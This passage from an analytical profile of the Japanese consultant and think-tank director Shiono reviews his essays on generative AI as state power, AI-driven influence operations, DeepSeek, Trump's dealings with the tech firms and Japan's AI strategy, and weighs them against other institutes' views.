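| Working group of the Digital Market Competition Council | Studies competition in markets with powerful digital platforms | Probably over |
| Startup investment committee, JBIC | Presumably reviews the state bank's investments in start-ups | Current in October 2025 |
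| Vice chair, Innovation Strategy Committee, Keizai Doyukai | Prepares proposals for an association of business executives | 2022 |
| Director of management and head of the emerging technologies group, IOG | Runs the think tank and its research on new technology | First post current in September 2026 |

The government panels Shiono sat on advise ministers, who make the decisions. For instance, the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, adopts the yearly plan. Shiono was one of many members on each panel, so his membership shows that officials wanted his advice but is little evidence of his influence on any policy.

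The Institute of Geoeconomics (IOG) gives no dates for his government posts and describes them inconsistently. The author note in Shiono, Saito, Umeda and colleagues (2025), *生成AIの開発競争をめぐる地経学* ("The geoeconomics of the generative AI race"), lists the two intellectual property posts beside his current jobs. IOG's English profile lists those posts and the green innovation group in the past tense. Both texts give the IGPI titles he held between October 2024 and December 2025, so it is unclear which is more recent. The author note omits the green innovation group, which suggests that he had left it. Only an older profile by the International House of Japan mentions the competition working group.

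He probably still heads the emerging technologies group too. The institute's page for *The Geoeconomics of Generative AI Development Race*, the English summary of the 2025 report, gives him that title. The page also mentions a teaching job that a colleague began in 2026, which suggests it is recent. But it still calls Shiono a managing director of IGPI, so his own entry is out of date.

### Generative AI as state power

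Shiono's first books were for business readers, including プロ脳のつくり方 (roughly "How to build a professional's brain"), which the National Diet Library names in its record of him. In 2020 he published *Digital Technology and the Dynamics of International Politics* with NewsPicks Publishing, the book arm of the news service on whose board he had sat in 2019. The book came out two years before ChatGPT, so his interest in technology and politics predates the generative AI boom.

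In *Will generative AI hold power in international relations?*, which IOG published in September 2023, Shiono asked how a state could use generative AI to gain power over others. His first answer was persuasion. Developers choose the text a model learns from, then adjust its behaviour using people's judgements of its answers. Companies use the second step to prevent unethical content, and Shiono argued that an authoritarian state could use both steps to build in its ideology, then have the model write propaganda around the clock. He thought volume mattered because whatever appears most often online tends to become influential.

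Shiono pointed to a series in the Chinese army's newspaper on using ChatGPT to confuse the public in target countries. He also cited Russia's Internet Research Agency, which reached 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 American election, and a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023. These examples show intent and opportunity more than effect. The Russian agency relied on human writers, and the number of users it reached doesn't show whether it changed any votes.

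Later evidence supports his forecast. *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), from the Polish research institute PISM, reported that spreaders of disinformation already used AI widely. It also described a growing threat, not covered in Shiono's essay, of outsiders tampering with the data used to train other people's models. A state that can do this may not need its own model to spread its views.

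His second answer was military and industrial use, including drones, robots, planning and training. The Pentagon had just set up a task force on generative AI. Kota Umeda, who wrote the chapter on the United States in the 2025 report, says the task force later identified 15 uses, from command decisions to budgeting. Umeda adds that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, but concludes that the United States still had no systematic way to turn its lead in AI into national power.

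In 2023, Shiono argued that Japan must develop its own generative AI. He said the state should help secure computing power while companies and university researchers competed to build the models. He did not estimate the cost or explain why Japan couldn't use an ally's model instead.

### Elections and influence operations

Shiono wrote about persuasion again in 2024, a year of many national elections. His essay *How to deal with influence operations in the era of generative AI* came out in Japanese on 27 March and in English in April. An influence operation is an organised attempt, often by a foreign state, to change what people in a country think or do.

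He compared these operations to internet marketing, since both sort people by their personal data and send each group a tailored message. Social media makes this easier, because people follow others who agree with them and algorithms show them more of what they already like. Generative AI adds cheap conversation, adapted to each person. He cited an experiment at the University of Notre Dame in which people discussed politics online with a mixture of humans and bots. Participants misjudged which was which 58 per cent of the time. (The Japanese version gives 58 per cent as the rate at which they took bots for humans, which is a narrower claim.)

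For Japan, he relied on a 2023 national survey. Private television was still the most common source of news (87.6 per cent), ahead of the internet (74.6 per cent). But 52.9 per cent of respondents did not care where the news they saw online came from, and Shiono inferred that they might give a personal blog the same weight as investigative reporting. The survey shows a weakness that a foreign state could exploit, but it can't show that a foreign state's messages change anyone's behaviour. His Japanese examples were false posts and mistranslations about the war in Ukraine, some of which were probably posted by users who wanted more views. He named no foreign operation against Japan that used AI.

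He did not treat everything made with AI as false. While former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan was in jail, his party used a cloned voice to deliver a message based on text Khan had written himself.

Shiono feared that Japanese people would either absorb false beliefs or stop believing any news, and that foreign states could then manipulate those who no longer trusted their own government. He wanted rules on the use of AI in political activity, monitoring by the platforms and more fact-checking by non-profit groups. Above all, he wanted citizens to become better at judging information.

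Kazuki Ichida, a cyber security researcher at Meiji University, gives a reason to doubt these remedies in *Challenges in Measures against Digital Influence Operations* (2024). He argues that China, Russia and Iran mainly want to widen existing divisions and distrust, so countermeasures that concentrate on disinformation miss their main aim. According to GGR's *Democracy and Human Rights Program*, a summary from the institute that published the paper, indiscriminate warnings may even deepen the distrust. Shiono saw the same danger, but Ichida's criticism applies to most of his remedies. Teaching people to check sources could help if it also shows them which sources deserve trust. Otherwise it might encourage the general disbelief Shiono feared.

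Platform monitoring soon became harder to rely on. Shiono noted in a later essay that Meta replaced its third-party fact-checking programme with a system run by volunteers in January 2025.

### DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download. Many commentators compared the shock of its release to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Shiono took up the comparison in July 2025 in *A 'Sputnik' moment in the global AI race*, but warned against overestimating the model.

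Governments had generally assumed that a country needed advanced chips, electricity and excellent researchers to compete in AI. DeepSeek claimed to have matched OpenAI's leading models for $5.6 million, less than a tenth of OpenAI's training costs, using a weaker type of Nvidia chip. Shiono reasoned that if DeepSeek had done so well with less computing power, its advantage must have been its people. Very few of them had studied in the United States or Europe. He concluded that talent was the true driver of competitiveness in AI, and that countries short of computing power, like Japan, could hope to catch up.

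The cost figure does not support so strong a conclusion. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the model on which it built R1, and left out research, earlier experiments and chips. Shiono also mentioned an allegation that DeepSeek had trained its model on output from OpenAI's, but he did not let it affect his conclusion. If the allegation is true, some of DeepSeek's efficiency came from OpenAI's spending. In the 2025 report he recommended studying this technique, called distillation, as a way for Japan to build small and capable models. Distillation is a sensible way for a follower to save money, but it depends on someone else building a better model first.

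Several research institutes rejected the Sputnik comparison. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* argued that DeepSeek's release was not a turning point in that competition. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* called it a new chapter instead, but agreed with Shiono that China had innovated quickly around American hardware restrictions. Ifri (2025), a French institute, attributed most of the alarm to DeepSeek being Chinese. American researchers had built a comparable reasoning model for less than $50, and almost nobody noticed. That example partly supports Shiono, since it suggests that a small team with little money can achieve a lot.

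The historian Chris Miller offers a stronger challenge to the claim about talent. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk for the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, he treated the production and distribution of computing power as central to international politics. Taiwan alone makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Good researchers can get more out of a limited supply of chips, but they can't do without them. Shiono himself came close to this view three months later, when he named a lack of money, and the resulting lack of computing power, as Japan's main problem in generative AI.

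The rest of the essay, on politics, is more persuasive. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had appeared beside China's premier and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping, while Nvidia's chief executive had met Donald Trump. Shiono predicted that the race would make AI executives politically powerful and that governments would try to use that power.

### Trump, the technology companies and the values inside AI

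He developed the American side of this argument in *Trump and America's tech giants*, published in The Japan Times (2025) on 1 October. During Trump's first term, the government brought competition cases against Google and Facebook, and the platforms suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol. But their chief executives were guests at his second inauguration. Shiono attributed the change partly to personality and partly to competition in AI, for which the companies needed chips, skilled staff and favourable policy. Trump repealed the Biden administration's main order on AI safety and privacy, and in July 2025 published a plan to build data centres faster and export American AI.

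EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, was more doubtful that the companies would gain, and argued that Trump's aggressive policies could hurt them in the long run. Shiono did see some drawbacks, and expected tariffs to raise expenses for firms with large hardware or retail businesses, such as Apple and Amazon. He also reported that Mark Zuckerberg had repeatedly visited Trump, apparently seeking help with the case against Meta. A federal judge ruled in Meta's favour that November.

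Shiono was most concerned about Trump's order against "woke AI", which demanded that language models avoid a bias towards liberal ideology. He argued that many democracies valued American models because they reflected liberal norms, unlike China's state-controlled ones, and that political intervention could weaken this appeal. He also argued that the winner of the AI race would export an ideology along with the technology, so he advised American allies to judge a model's values as well as its abilities.

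The order covered only models bought by federal agencies, so it would affect foreign users only if companies changed their ordinary products to suit the government. Shiono gave no example of a company doing this. Mariko Togashi, his colleague at IOG, shared his broader worry about allies. In *Will Trump's tech policies propel U.S. success against China?* (2025), she argued that shifts in values, including less emphasis on diversity, could widen the gap between Washington and its partners.

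### Japan as a middle power

The October 2025 report compares the United States, China, Europe and Japan. Shiono led the group that produced it, and he wrote the foreword and the chapter on Japan. Umeda covered the United States and Europe. Kousuke Saito, a professor at Sophia University, wrote the chapter on China and the recommendations, so those parts do not necessarily represent Shiono's own views.

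In his chapter, Shiono still holds the ideal from his 2023 essay that a sovereign state should preferably develop and control its own foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products are built, but he now describes the obstacles. Japanese ministries' requests for AI spending rose from ¥57.6 billion in 2015 to ¥164.1 billion in 2024, yet OpenAI alone raised about ¥1 trillion in 2024. Sakana AI, an unusually successful Tokyo start-up, raised about ¥30 billion. Large Japanese companies had built models that were good at Japanese and cheap to run, but these were much smaller than the leading American models and had few users abroad.

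Shiono gave much of the credit for keeping Japan in the race to GENIAC, a government programme that has subsidised computing power for model developers since 2024. The state obtained some of that computing power from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which shows the limits of independence. Shiono acknowledged that Japan relies on American cloud services and freely available models. He said the country faced a dilemma because it wanted both some sovereignty and the efficiency of sharing the work with others. His priorities were to secure computing power with allies, to keep developing models with Japanese data, and to develop AI independently for national security. He also wanted Japan to have enough researchers who understood how the leading models worked.

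Saito went further, recommending that Japan partly withdraw from the race to build foundation models. He argued that it should put its limited resources into uses such as defence, manufacturing, medicine and education, while investing enough in models to stay familiar with the technology. He compared this with the car industry, where Japanese manufacturers failed to develop successful operating systems, bought foreign ones and stayed competitive. The comparison is useful on cost but weaker on sovereignty, because foreign AI models, unlike car operating systems, can influence their users' political opinions, a risk Saito acknowledged.

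Others shared the report's diagnosis. The Japan Times noted in March 2025 that Japan had produced no foundation models between 2019 and 2023, against 182 from the United States and 30 from China. Sugita (2025), in *Has Japan already capitulated in the great global AI race?*, warned of the country's greatest defeat since the Second World War, a bleaker outlook than that of Saito's plan for a "middle power".

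Saito also called for faster regulation and closer work with the European Union, as well as with the United States and Asian countries. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes Japan's usual method as "soft law", guidance that companies follow voluntarily. Saito saw the AI law of May 2025 as a possible move towards binding rules. The move was modest, because the law sets no penalties for companies.

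Shiono writes about these policies while advising and investing in companies that they affect. IGPI owns shares in an AI company, and more public money for computing power or start-ups could help its clients. His chapter also cites work from Matsuo's laboratory several times, and IGPI has had a partnership with the laboratory. The author note discloses his posts at IGPI and JBIC but not the partnership. These interests are relevant but do not prove bias. The laboratory is prominent enough to belong in any account of Japanese AI, and Shiono's call for rules on political uses of AI has no obvious benefit for his firm.

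### AI safety and loss of control

When Shiono writes about control of AI, he means control by a country or a company. In his four IOG essays on AI and his chapter on Japan, he does not discuss whether people might lose control of an AI system itself. He mentions artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, only as the goal of a commercial race. He came closest in 2023, when he warned that generative AI without ethical restrictions could fill the internet with disinformation and computer viruses. In the chapter, he calls for models whose safety Japan has checked and for rules that make AI trustworthy, but he does not say which dangers the checks should cover.

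This omission may reflect the institute's subject, and it does not show that he thinks the risk is negligible. The article he signed with the JSAI ethics committee in 2016 treated the risk as remote. But the omission matters for his advice, because he urges Japan to stay in the race without considering whether competition might make developers less careful.

### AI and the work of consultants

In his message as chief executive on IGPI's website, Shiono writes that boards now routinely discuss everything from AI to geopolitics. He argues that as AI takes over intellectual tasks, consultants need a view across many fields and the ability to move people, who are full of contradictions. He therefore wants IGPI to train generalist managers rather than narrow specialists.

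The prediction is reasonable, but it also advertises IGPI, which has always sold hands-on work with managers. He offers no evidence that AI will be worse at persuasion than at analysis, and his own essay on influence operations gives some reason to doubt it. He had already discussed the threat to consultants' jobs with a young colleague in January 2025, in an episode of his podcast listed by Audible. In the report that October, he wrote that AI was unlikely to stop replacing human work. IGPI's founder, Kazuhiko Toyama, made the point more starkly in February 2026, in slides titled *AX（AIトランスフォーメーション）・ホワイトカラー消滅時代の働き方*, about how to work in an age when white-collar jobs disappear.

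Shiono has made most of his recent statements in conversations. He discussed the 2025 report with Saito and Umeda in a video, *生成AIを巡る地経学:2025年末の現在地*, on the state of generative AI at the end of that year. In January 2026 he devoted a podcast episode to IGPI's list of ten global risks for Japanese companies, with the list's author, 沓掛広和, as his guest. His conversation with Takeshi Niinami that September was headlined with a warning that companies whose managers ignore geopolitics would not survive.
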